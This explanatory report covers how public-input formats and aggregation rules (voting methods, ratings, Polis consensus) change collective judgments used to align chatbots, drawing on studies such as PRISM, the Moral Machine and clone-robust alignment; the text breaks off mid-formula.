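# How the format of public input shapes collective judgments about AI behaviour

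## How a question to many people becomes a collective judgment

Chatbot developers and researchers have begun to ask the public how a chatbot should behave. Some ask for votes on written principles. Others ask people to choose between two chatbot responses, rank or rate several, give reasons in their own words, or meet and discuss. The way organisers ask for a judgment is called the elicitation format. It includes what they show people, which answers they allow, and whether information or discussion comes first. The aggregation rule is the procedure that combines the individual answers into one result, which a developer may then use to train a model.

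The same people, with the same opinions, can reach different collective judgments under different formats, as students of elections have long known. Their field, social choice theory, studies procedures that combine votes, preferences or judgments into a group decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, it began with two 18th-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda.

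### Three winners from one hundred people

In this invented example, a user asks a chatbot a contested political question, and the developer is considering three ways for it to respond. In A, the chatbot declines to discuss the matter. In B, it sets out the main arguments on each side. In C, it gives its own view, with reasons. One hundred people have an opinion on all three behaviours and could rate each from 0 to 10.

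| | A: declines | B: both sides | C: own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from each of 55 people | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Rating from each of 45 people | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Single choice (votes) | **55** | 0 | 45 |
| Mean rating | 3.85 | 5.55 | **5.60** |
| Approval of everything rated 5 or more | 55 | **100** | 45 |

A's mean rating is (55 × 7 + 45 × 0) / 100 = 3.85, B's is (55 × 6 + 45 × 5) / 100 = 5.55, and C's is (55 × 2 + 45 × 10) / 100 = 5.60. A wins if each person names a favourite, C wins if the organisers average everyone's ratings, and B wins an approval vote, in which each person marks every option as acceptable or not.

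The single choice records only each person's favourite. B receives no votes, although nobody in the group dislikes it, and the tally doesn't show that 45 people rate the winner at zero. The approval vote records which options each person finds acceptable, but not how highly they rate each one. The 45 rate B at 5, just over the threshold, and C at 10, but both approvals count the same. The result also depends on where people draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable. If everyone approved only of options rated 7 or more, B would drop from 100 approvals to none and A would win.

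The mean rating takes into account how high or low each rating is, so C wins even though a majority gives it a 2. The margin is so small that B would have come first if one of the 45 had rated C at 4 instead of 10.

Real elections offer a rough counterpart. In the survey behind *Comparing Voting Methods*, more than 2,000 people voted on the 2016 US presidential candidates in several ways: plurality (one vote each, most votes wins), approval, ratings, and instant runoff (voters rank the candidates, who are then eliminated in turn). One group saw four candidates, and the other saw nine. Only the longer list included Bernie Sanders. In the nine-candidate group, Sanders won by every standard criterion that the authors computed from participants' preferences. According to *Comparing Voting Methods*, approval and ratings "might" have elected him, whereas plurality and instant runoff elected Hillary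 Clinton.

*Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* reports on an experiment during the 2012 French presidential election, in which 2,340 voters in three cities took part, out of about 5,000 invited. The results suggest that the official two-round vote favoured candidates who stir strong feelings, while grading favoured candidates with broad support across the electorate. A and B in the invented case differ in roughly this way. But voters know presidential candidates far better than most people know the options for a chatbot's behaviour, so these results are a reason to expect format effects in AI surveys but don't show how large those effects would be.

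### The stages of the process

Asking for ratings instead of a single choice is one of several decisions organisers make. A full process has six stages, and their decisions at each stage can change the outcome.

1. They choose the participants. With the two blocs reversed, 45 people of the first kind and 55 of the second, C would have won the single choice. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, list the usual sources of evaluators for language models, among them the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk, and suggest that developers borrow from research on how to select representative citizens' assemblies.
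2. They decide what participants see, which may be a general principle or a set of concrete answers. The list itself matters. Suppose the developer adds a reworded copy of A, and the 55 split 28 to 27 between the two versions. C then wins the single choice with 45 votes, and nobody has changed their mind. Conitzer and colleagues expect such near-copies to be quite common among chatbot responses.
3. They fix the allowed answers. A good format, for Conitzer and colleagues, is natural for people to use, informative about their values, and of a type that developers can use to align a system. Comments in an open text box do well on the first two counts and, at least with the methods of 2024, badly on the third.
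4. They may give participants information or let them talk to each other before they answer. Here opinions themselves can change, so a different result may reflect different views and not merely a different way of recording them.
5. They apply an aggregation rule.
6. They translate the result into something a model can learn from. "B wins" leaves open which questions count as contested and which arguments deserve a place in the answer. Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project that trained a model on principles chosen with the help of public votes, had to make this step, and so did OpenAI's 2025 study of public input on its own written rules.

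Organisers can rarely recover information lost at an early stage. For example, if they collect only favourites, they cannot work out afterwards how the 45 felt about A.

### Separating the format from the rule

Researchers who study participatory budgeting, in which residents help divide public money, have names for the two things that produced three winners. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025) call the interface and elicitation format the frontend and the aggregation rule the backend. Citing earlier studies, they note that simpler frontends take less effort but capture preferences in less detail.

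Holding the answers fixed isolates the effect of the rule used to combine them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, it is not hard to find cases where different methods pick different winners from the same votes. Conitzer and colleagues construct one with 23 voters and three options, here called X, Y and Z.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
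| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

The Borda count awards two points for a first place and one for a second. Z wins with 25 points, against 24 for Y and 20 for X. Instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and transfers its six votes to those voters' second choices. X then beats Y by 12 to 11. A third method, ranked pairs, starts from head-to-head majorities and drops the narrowest one where they contradict each other. It elects Y. All three methods use the same rankings, so the winners differ only because the rules do.

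Isolating the format means holding the rule fixed and changing how people answer. Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues came close to this during the first round of the 2012 French election. Their participants rated the candidates on one of four numerical scales: 0 or 1; −1, 0 or 1; 0, 1 or 2; and 0 to 20. The scales were not interchangeable, because people did more than stretch or shrink the same opinion to fit, although the order in which they placed the candidates stayed broadly consistent. Negative grades in particular had a symbolic meaning that affected some candidates more than others. Changing the scale might therefore change the winner, even with the same candidates.

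In most public consultations, the format of the answers and the rule for combining them change together, because each rule needs a particular kind of answer. Averaging, for example, works on ratings but not directly on rankings. An analyst can assign points to the positions in a ranking, as Borda did, but the analyst is then choosing the size of the gaps between options, which may not match the respondents' views. For the 55 in the invented group, B is one point below A and four points above C, but Borda's scoring makes the two gaps equal.

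Ratings allow more ways of picking a winner than single choices do. From the ratings in the first table, an analyst could elect A by counting favourites, B by treating 5 as the cutoff for approval, or C by taking the mean. From the single choices, the analyst could find only A. To find the other two winners, the analyst would have to guess how people feel about options other than their favourite, and such guesses do badly. Amster and colleagues asked Israeli participants for their ideal division of a budget, then had them choose between pairs of less-than-ideal ones. None of the five standard formulas they compared consistently explained the choices of most participants.

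Even ratings are an imperfect basis for computing the results of other voting methods, because people who expect an average may answer differently from people who expect a count of favourites. *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* attributes part of its result to tactical voting under the official system. An approval vote computed from ratings, for example, may not match the one that the same people would have cast.

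### Rankings, ratings and Arrow's theorem

A choice or a ranking is an ordinal answer, which gives only the order of a person's preferences. A rating from 0 to 10 is meant as a cardinal answer, which also gives their intensity, or how strongly the person prefers one option to another. In the invented group, 55 people rank the options A, B, C and 45 rank them C, B, A. These rankings do not show that the 55 barely mind whether they get A or B, or that the 45 care a great deal about getting C.

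The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that ordinal answers impose a limit on every aggregation rule. The 23 voters above already show the trouble. A majority prefers X to Y (12 to 11), a majority prefers Y to Z (13 to 10), and a majority prefers Z to X (15 to 8). The group's preference runs in a circle, although each voter's own ranking is perfectly orderly. Condorcet had described such circles in 1785. Arrow asked whether some cleverer rule could avoid them, and set five conditions, given here in the version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014):

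- The rule works for any combination of rankings that people may submit.
- It always returns an ordering of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- There is no single person whose preferences always prevail.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how individuals order those two.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five.

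Rules in use tend not to meet the last condition, so opinions about a third option can decide a contest between two others. In a worked case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three voters rank four options, and option Q leads option P by 11 Borda points to 10. A voter who already preferred P to Q then moves Q from second place to last. P now leads by 10 to 9, though no voter has changed their preference between the two. When organisers collect rankings of chatbot answers, the result between two answers can likewise depend on what else is on the list.

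Public input can still be coherent despite the theorem, which most social choice theorists now read as a description of trade-offs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One way around the problem exists when all the options lie along one line and each person likes them less the further they are from a favourite point. With an odd number of voters, head-to-head majorities then never form a circle. There is some evidence that discussion can bring a group's opinions closer to this pattern.

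The other way out is to collect more than rankings. Suppose people grade each option, and the group's grade is the median, the one in the middle when all the grades stand in order. This rule satisfies grade-based versions of all five conditions for an odd number of people. Arrow himself acknowledged late in life that his theorem had left grading out. (In the invented group, median grades would be 7 for A, 6 for B and 2 for C, so a rule based on ratings can also elect A.)

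Grades only help if they mean the same thing to everyone, which surveys can hardly check. Amartya Sen, another economist, showed that cardinal answers escape Arrow's result only if they can also be compared between people. Suppose an analyst suspects that some participants in the invented group give high marks less readily than others, and stretches each person's ratings so that their least-liked option gets 0 and their favourite gets 10. The 55 now give A, B and C the values 10, 8 and 0, while the 45 stay at 0, 5 and 10. The means become 5.50 for A, 6.65 for B and 4.50 for C, so B wins instead of C, although each person's relative preferences are unchanged. The answers alone can't show whether the raw or the stretched numbers are the right ones to add.

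### How judgments reach a model

Human judgments shape a language model by two main routes, both of which Conitzer and colleagues describe. In the first, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. They adjust the reward model until the gap between two scores matches how often people preferred one answer to the other, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The second route starts from a constitution, a written list of principles for training or evaluating a model. A language model repeatedly revises its own answers using principles from the list, and developers train the chatbot on the revisions. A language model given some of the principles also judges pairs of answers in place of a person, and developers use those judgments to train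 the reward model.

Training on comparisons and writing a constitution both require aggregating people's views. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that when people disagree, the usual training method ranks answers exactly by their Borda scores, in an idealised setting with unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give each answer any score. Developers therefore use a voting rule even if they never chose one. Some accidentally apply a different rule by first reducing each comparison to its majority verdict, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. With a constitution, somebody has to combine people's views about the principles and then decide what happens when two principles conflict.

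For the invented group, Borda scoring gives A 110 points, B 100 and C 90. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule tends to favour compromise answers over polarising ones, but when two blocs rank the answers in exactly opposite order, the larger bloc's ranking prevails. The reward model would score refusal highest, and the 45 zeros would not affect it.

This hidden voting is central to the argument for bringing social choice theory into AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions and values. Conitzer and colleagues argue that choosing the participants, format and rule explicitly would probably produce fairer systems, catch considerations that a narrow group misses, and win broader acceptance. They also concede that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions. It usually assumes that people have definite preferences and report them with some random error, but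 research on moral choices has found that some people become indecisive when asked.

Halpern and colleagues describe two complications that ordinary elections lack. The possible answers to a prompt are practically unlimited, so a reward model must generalise from a few comparisons to answers, prompts and people it has no data on. A reward model with attractive voting properties also does not guarantee a chatbot with the same properties, and the chatbot's behaviour is what matters in the end. Social choice theory seems more useful for exposing choices that developers already make than for ensuring that a well-chosen rule carries through to the finished product.

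### Three questions for every format

The views that appear in a collective judgment depend on both who takes part and which options they are given. For example, if participants must choose between three chatbot responses that all answer the user directly, someone who wanted the chatbot to ask the user a question first cannot express that opinion.

The 45 supporters of C hold a minority position, meaning here a view held by fewer than half of the participants, whether or not its holders share a demographic trait. They rate the answer selected by the single choice at 0 and the one selected by the approval vote at 5. An election for a single office can have only one winner, but a chatbot can use more than one answer. Conitzer and colleagues point out that it could vary its answer to a controversial question between conversations, or merge several popular answers into one reply, and that rules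 for electing committees could help choose which answers to use.

Ordinal formats don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another. Theorists call the worst-case loss in average satisfaction that results "distortion". Formats that do record intensity raise the moral question of whether 45 people who care a lot should outweigh 55 who care less. They also let people sway the result by exaggerating. If each of the 55 had rated C at 1 instead of 2, C's mean would have fallen to 5.05 and B would have won. Conitzer and colleagues recommend the median for this reason, since nobody can pull it closer to their own rating by misreporting. But the median protects against exaggeration by ignoring how far the extreme ratings lie from the middle. A's median would still be 7 if the 45 people who rated it 0 had rated it 6.

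## What participants are shown: principles, example conversations and answer options

Organisers partly determine the result before anyone answers, because participants can judge only what they are shown. If the developer in the invented example had left B off the list of candidate behaviours (possible ways for a model to respond), no aggregation rule could have chosen it. The level of detail also matters. The developer could ask people whether they agree that a chatbot should present both sides of contested questions, or show them a question about rent control with three finished answers.

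### Principles and example conversations

A principle covers many conversations. People can debate it, vote on it and later hold a developer to it. But its wording doesn't show the hard cases. Someone can sincerely endorse both "be helpful" and "avoid harm" without having a view on what a chatbot should tell a stranger who asks how to pick a lock. Two people who agree on the wording may picture different behaviour.

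An example conversation makes the conflict visible. As Halpern and colleagues point out, people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at describing it, since their judgments rest on tacit knowledge and fine trade-offs. This is one reason developers collect verdicts on finished answers. But a vote for an answer doesn't show which of its features mattered, such as its length, tone, layout or a factual error. Each answer also responds to a single prompt, so organisers have to choose the prompts, as OpenAI did for its 2025 study. Somebody then has to work out what a verdict on rent control implies for a question about immigration.

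These format choices would matter little if people judged conversations by the principles they endorse. The public dataset PRISM allows a partial check of whether they do, because the same people both endorsed principles and judged conversations.

### Stated priorities and actual ratings

PRISM's participants were crowdworkers recruited in late 2023 with the aim of forming a geographically and demographically varied group. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a working paper by Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), analysed the answers of 1,396 of them, who lived in 35 countries.

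Participants first used sliders from 0 to 100 to say how important it was that an AI model be factual, safe, creative and so on. They then held up to seven conversations, some on any subject they liked and others about their values or a controversial topic. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. After each conversation, participants scored their top-rated answer on the same attributes and said how much each attribute had influenced their choice. The analysis covers 29,347 of the rated answers to opening messages.

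One weakness of abstract questions, already visible in the slider ratings, is that nearly everyone rates almost everything as important. Average importance was 89.6 for helpfulness, 88.7 for being factual and informative, 86.8 for fluency and 80.5 for safety. Only one of the seven attributes analysed, reflecting the participant's own values or culture, averaged near the middle of the scale, at 54.2. Thirty-three participants gave all seven the same score. Chen and colleagues therefore worked mainly with relative priorities, meaning how far each participant rated an attribute above or below their own average.

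The ratings analysis compared answers to the same prompt rated by the same person, which removes differences in what people asked and how generously they score. It also adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. Each standard deviation of extra length was associated with 5.56 more points, lists and headings with 1.93 more, and refusals or "as an AI" disclaimers with 2.14 fewer. The sliders covered none of these features. Model and screen position accounted for 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding seven text measures designed to match the seven attributes raised this to 22.6%, while instead adding five features that the survey never mentioned raised it to 23.1%.

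The researchers then tested whether people who prioritise an attribute also reward it more, and found that this depended on how they measured the attribute.

| Measure of an attribute | How it works | Average link between priority and rating |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | One feature of the text, such as the number of caution phrases for safety | 0.00 |
| Fitted mixture | Twelve text features, weighted by how well they predict people's perceptions | 0.33 |
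| Perceived profile | Other participants' average opinion of the model that wrote the answer | 0.85 |

A link of zero means that people who prioritise an attribute give it no more weight in their ratings than others do. With text proxies there was no link on average. With perceived profiles there was one: participants who cared relatively more about creativity, for instance, tended to give higher ratings to models that other people found creative. (The fitted mixture lies in between, and Chen and colleagues could not statistically separate it from either neighbour.)

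They weigh four explanations for a link that is weak or that changes with the measure. The explanations can overlap.

- People may have limited insight into what drives their judgments. If that were the whole story, the link should stay weak even when the measure matches what people perceive, and it doesn't. But the test also needs reliable estimates of what each person rewards. Estimates from two halves of the same person's conversations correlated at only 0.021 on average.
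- The text proxies may miss what people mean. This has good support. The count of caution phrases had almost no relation to how safe people found an answer, and the density of numbers and names had almost none to how factual they found it. Longer answers, by contrast, did strike people as more factual.
- Perceived profiles may do well because they average many opinions, or because they pick up general quality. Models that people rated highly on one attribute tended to score highly on all of them, with an average correlation of 0.92. Against this, a link of 0.29 remained after the researchers removed general quality, and pairing each priority with the wrong attribute made it disappear.
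- People may want different things in different conversations, so that no single priority can describe them. Length counted for more when the topic was controversial or the prompt was long, and refusals cost a model less on controversial topics.

Mismatched measures and changing contexts both seem to matter, but the data can't show how much each contributes. Nobody varied the length of an answer while keeping its content fixed, so people may have rewarded longer answers for their extra content. No independent reader checked whether the answers were accurate or suitably cautious. Participants described only the answer they had rated highest, and did so after the conversation was over, so they may have been rationalising. The comparison of the three measures was not part of the original analysis plan. The models date from late 2023 and their answers were capped in length, so the preference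 for longer answers may not extend to the much longer ones that current systems can produce.

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to separate the explanations. Researchers would vary qualities such as accuracy independently of features such as length, and ask people about both before showing them any answers.

PRISM contains some evidence that concrete questions help. Participants commented on each conversation, and those who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in later conversations, while those who had asked for more detail gave it more. Their relative priorities on the sliders did not predict the weight they gave to length. The researchers' rules for detecting these requests found only about a fifth of them, so the strength of the connection is uncertain. The comments also barely helped predict individual choices. A statistical model with no personal information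 ranked 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding the comments improved this by 0.13 percentage points, and adding the sliders brought no detectable improvement.

A public vote on principles like "be factual" would not show that people reward length. If people rate finished answers instead, a model trained on those ratings could learn to write at length because long answers seem more factual, even though nobody asked for longer answers.

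### The Moral Machine and its missing option

Participants in PRISM could give every answer a low rating, but many formats make people choose from the options offered. This is a problem if the option they want is missing, and it led to a dispute over the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 40 million decisions from website visitors about what a self-driving car should do when it could not avoid killing someone. The decisions were made in ten languages and came from 233 countries and territories. Each scenario offered two outcomes. For example, the car might hit a wall and kill its three passengers, one of them a young girl, or swerve and kill an athlete and his dog who were crossing on a red light. The scenarios varied nine characteristics, including the number of victims and their age, gender, fitness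 and social status. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each characteristic mattered. On average, participants preferred to spare the young over the old, women over men, and people of high status over people of low status.

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18.25 million of the site's comparisons, from 1.3 million people, to build an automated system that chooses outcomes in new dilemmas. They modelled each voter's preferences and combined these models into one. They also proved that, given their assumptions about how preferences vary, all the common voting rules would accept the same winner. So using another of these rules would not have made up for anything missing from the original questions.

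Visitors to the Moral Machine site could not say that gender or age should play no role. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested the effect of adding that option. Their main analysis covers 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, from samples built to resemble the national populations. They randomly assigned participants to one of two groups. One group had to choose which of two sets of people to kill to save the other. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of both sets equally. Each question concerned a single characteristic, unlike those in the Moral Machine.

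The group with two choices closely reproduced the Moral Machine's results. When they had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women. In the group with three choices, 97.9% wanted the car to treat men and women equally. A large majority for one side of a two-option question can therefore come from a population that overwhelmingly prefers equal treatment. In another study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two cars they would allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, while the other's also depended on personal features such as age and status. The first car got 89.9% of the choices.

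In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, accept that their participants had no way to state a preference for equality. But they argue that anyone who wanted the car to ignore age could have chosen without regard to age in every scenario. If millions had done so, age would have had no effect on the results. They also see an advantage in scenarios that set one priority against another, whereas Bigman and Gray's questions raise each one in isolation.

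Their sharpest objection is that the first two choices in the new experiment contain the word "kill" and the third does not. An equally accurate third choice, that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately, would sound much worse. Bigman and Gray had run a version with more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 points lower than in the main study. It remained high for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but on lawfulness a majority (53.1%) now preferred to spare people who obey the law. This version also used a different sample, an online panel of Americans, so the wording may not explain the whole drop.

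Awad and colleagues also collected answers in a third format. After 13 decisions, visitors to the Moral Machine could adjust a slider for each characteristic, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. They report the final slider positions for 585,531 users.

| Characteristic | Two-outcome scenarios | Question with an equality option | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Strongly favour saving more | Most favour saving more | Strongly favour saving more |
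| Age | Strongly favour the young | About 80% choose equality | Strongly favour the young |
| Gender | Weakly favour women | 97.9% choose equality | Equality most common |
| Social status | Favour high status | Equality most common | Equality most common |

Participants in all three formats generally judged that the number of lives should count, and those offered an equality option generally judged that gender and status should not. Awad and colleagues concede that the scenarios may have captured a bias about status that people would not want a car to act on. The main disagreement is over age, where the slider results seem to match those from the scenarios, but each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices. This may have pulled the final answers towards the scenario results, although more than 99% of these users moved at least one slider. People may also have no settled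 view for the formats to uncover, as Awad and colleagues acknowledge.

A consultation about chatbots can repeat the Moral Machine's omission of an equal-treatment option. Suppose organisers ask whether a model should speak more frankly about drug doses to nurses or to patients. Unless participants can answer "equally frankly to both", the organisers will get a ranking of the two groups from people who may not want to rank them.

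### Answers that a model never writes

The Moral Machine's designers chose to offer only two outcomes. In chatbot research, an option is more often missing by accident, because a language model writes the candidate answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, people's choices among them can't reveal this difference.

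Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested how common the problem is. They used the polling company YouGov to recruit 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose between four answers to each. One was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 model. Of the other three, which the researchers prepared, two leaned in opposite directions on some value and one was balanced. The analysis concentrated on two contrasts that political scientists use to compare societies: traditional and religious values against secular and rational ones, and survival (economic and physical security) against self-expression.

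In every country, people's choices varied widely on both contrasts. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, every model's answers were almost exclusively secular and self-expressive, and only 41% of participants' scores fell within the range the models covered. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models leaned the other way. The 41% figure depends on the researchers' decisions to leave out cases in which people picked the default answer and to use another language model, GPT-4o, to classify the models' answers. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time.

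Candidate answers are usually drawn separately from the same model, but this did little to produce a range of values. On average across models, a set of four answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Making the choice of words more random did not reliably widen the range. When the researchers had a model write all four answers together and told it that they should "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

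They also tested whether a wider range of candidate answers affects training. Using prompts from PRISM, they fine-tuned models towards each of the four values in turn. With ordinary candidates, including PRISM's original answers from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models beat their untrained versions on the value in question about half the time, roughly what chance would predict. With deliberately varied answers from a single model, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o, rather than people, picked the preferred answers and scored the trained models. The experiment is therefore good evidence that no method can learn a preference from options that don't express it, but weaker evidence of how much real participants' choices would improve a model. The result is also relevant to the study by Chen and colleagues, because PRISM's participants could not reward a kind of answer that no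 model had written.

Meta used the new sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For the opening message of each conversation, participants chose among four answers, three deliberately varied and one default. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement about a single prompt, which PRISM doesn't allow because only one person judged each of its prompts.

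Organisers can also take candidate answers from people instead of models. *CommunityBench* (2026), a test of how well models match the preferences of online communities, uses Reddit comments. It removes near-duplicates, picks comments that differ in popularity and emotional tone, and rejects any too similar to one already in the set. This ensures some contrast, but an angry comment and a cheerful one may express the same opinion.

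Even with a varied pool, someone has to decide which options to compare. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of choosing them with 193 crowdworkers, who compared policies for allocating critical-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each participant answered one series of random pairs and another in which an algorithm used their earlier answers to select the next pair. Half started with the random series and half with the algorithm's, and everyone could say that they were indifferent. At the end, participants chose between the two policies recommended on the basis of their answers to each series. The algorithm's recommendations did 21% better than those from random pairs. However, the algorithm assumes that people judge a policy by adding up a fixed list of measures of efficiency and fairness,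 so it can't detect a concern that isn't on the list.

### Near-duplicate answers

When a model writes many versions of one answer, the repetition can change the result. The previous section showed how a reworded copy of answer A splits A's votes when participants choose only one answer. When participants rank the answers, a copy can also determine which of two other answers wins.

Suppose ten people rank three answers to a health question: a detailed one, a short one and a refusal. Seven of them rank the detailed answer first, the short one second and the refusal last. The other three worry that details could do harm, so they rank the short answer first, the refusal second and the detailed answer last. The organisers again use the Borda count, which gives an answer one point for each answer ranked below it. Then they add a reworded version of the refusal as a fourth answer.

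| Answer | Points with one refusal | Points with two refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | **14** | 21 |
| Short | 13 | **23** |
| Refusals | 3 | 16 between them |

The detailed answer wins at first, by 14 points (7 × 2) to 13 (7 × 1 + 3 × 2). After a second refusal is added, it loses by 21 points (7 × 3) to 23 (7 × 2 + 3 × 3), although nobody has changed their mind and seven of the ten still rank it first. All ten prefer the short answer to a refusal and only seven prefer the detailed one, so each extra refusal gives the short answer ten more points and the detailed answer seven, however people order the refusals.

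The same effect can occur in reward models, because the usual training method behaves much like a Borda count. Near-duplicates are also hard to avoid. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few typical replies, which recur with different phrasing, order or length. The number of versions of each reply depends on how the developer generated and filtered the answers, and may have little to do with what people want.

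Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) turn this into a formal requirement in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. Adding an answer close enough to an existing one should barely change the existing scores, and the two answers should score almost the same. Formally, for any tolerance δ > 0, there must be a distance ε > 0 such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one changes no existing score by more than δ. They prove that the standard method does not meet this requirement.

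Their remedy is to weight answers by how distinctive they are. A computer represents each answer as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer. In their illustration, three answers at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy is added beside the third, the pair have a combined weight of 0.42, and the other two drop only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. Comparisons with an answer count in proportion to its weight, so many copies of an answer have little more influence than one would. In the health example, if each refusal counts for half, the detailed answer again gets 14 points (7 + 3.5 + 3.5) and the short one 13 (3 + 5 + 5).

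Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method meets their requirement, provided that people feel similarly about similar answers and that there are enough comparisons between every pair. They also tested it on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of reader who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, descriptions about romance scored highest at first, but those about art came first after the researchers added near-copies to the data. Under the weighted method, the scores barely moved. The experiment confirms that the problem can occur, using simulated readers and a dataset designed to contain near-copies. The researchers say that it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice, and that real answers to such a prompt might not fall into such distinct groups.

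Developers also have to decide when two answers are close enough to count as copies, because, as Halpern and colleagues note, the weights depend on how the computer measures similarity between texts. Collective Constitutional AI removed duplicate principles from its list, which required a similar decision. A computer might classify two refusals as duplicates if they differ only in that one gives a helpline number, but someone in distress could strongly prefer one to the other.

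## Agree or disagree votes on written principles

Participants can also write the options themselves and vote on one another's proposals, so the list doesn't depend entirely on a model or a research team. Polis, an open-source web application from 2012, works this way. Governments, journalists and activists have used it to consult the public, and Collective Constitutional AI used it in 2023 to collect principles. Participants see one statement at a time, rather than comparing two, and vote agree, disagree or pass. The organisers then look for statements that people with different outlooks accept.

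### From votes to opinion groups

In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the Polis tool, which their own organisations develop. An organiser writes an open question and usually adds some seed statements to give the first visitors something to vote on. Participants vote on statements and can add short ones of their own. Nobody can reply to a statement, which makes it harder to pull the conversation off topic. Moderators either approve each new statement before others see it or remove unsuitable ones later. Small and colleagues recommend light moderation because it saves participants' time, but warn that it can introduce bias.

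In 2015 the Taiwanese consultation project vTaiwan used Polis to ask how the country should regulate the ride-hailing company Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part, and 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. The analysis kept the 98 statements that passed moderation and the 1,238 participants who cast at least seven votes. These participants split into one camp for Uber and one against it. Both camps agreed that drivers should have liability insurance and that regulation should be fair. A change of wording could turn agreement into division. For example, the anti-Uber camp tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers have bad manners, but didn't dispute that taxi services could improve.

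To find such camps, the software arranges the votes in a table with one row per participant and one column per statement. Agree counts as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Many cells are empty because few people vote on everything. The software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. If three people agree with a statement and one disagrees, the software enters +0.5 for everyone who hasn't seen it.

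A standard technique called principal component analysis then finds the two directions in which participants' votes differ most, which become the axes of a map. People who vote alike appear close together. Filling in missing votes with averages pulls people who have cast few votes towards the centre, so the software multiplies their distance from the centre by √(total statements / statements voted on). For someone who has voted on 25 of 100 statements, this doubles the distance. Finally, a clustering algorithm divides the map into two to five opinion groups, using the number that makes the groups most compact and clearly separated.

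A minority can disappear at several points in this procedure. In the Uber conversation, the two directions on the map accounted for 22% and 6.2% of the variation in votes. Some of the remaining 72% was presumably noise, but people who differed mainly on a third issue would not have stood apart on the map. Polis also reports at least two groups even when opinion is not really divided, and it has to merge camps if there are more than five.

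Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, questions the procedure on democratic grounds. Filling in missing votes attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. Principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data, and the clustering algorithm minimises total distance, so it may put some people in a group whose centre is far from their own views. Grossi points to "fair clustering" methods with other objectives. He raises these as open research problems and doesn't measure how often Polis misplaces people.

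### Group-aware consensus

Polis uses the opinion groups to calculate a score called group-aware consensus, or "group-informed consensus" in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023). For each group, the software first estimates the probability that a member would agree with a statement:

P(agree) = (1 + members who agreed) / (2 + members who voted)

The extra 1 and 2 are a smoothing term, which prevents a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate. The estimate is 1/2 before anyone has voted and 2/3 after a single agree vote. The term matters less as votes accumulate. Passes count in the denominator, so a pass lowers the estimate as much as a disagree vote does.

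The score of a statement is the product of these estimates over all groups:

Group-aware consensus = P(agree) in group 1 × P(agree) in group 2 × …

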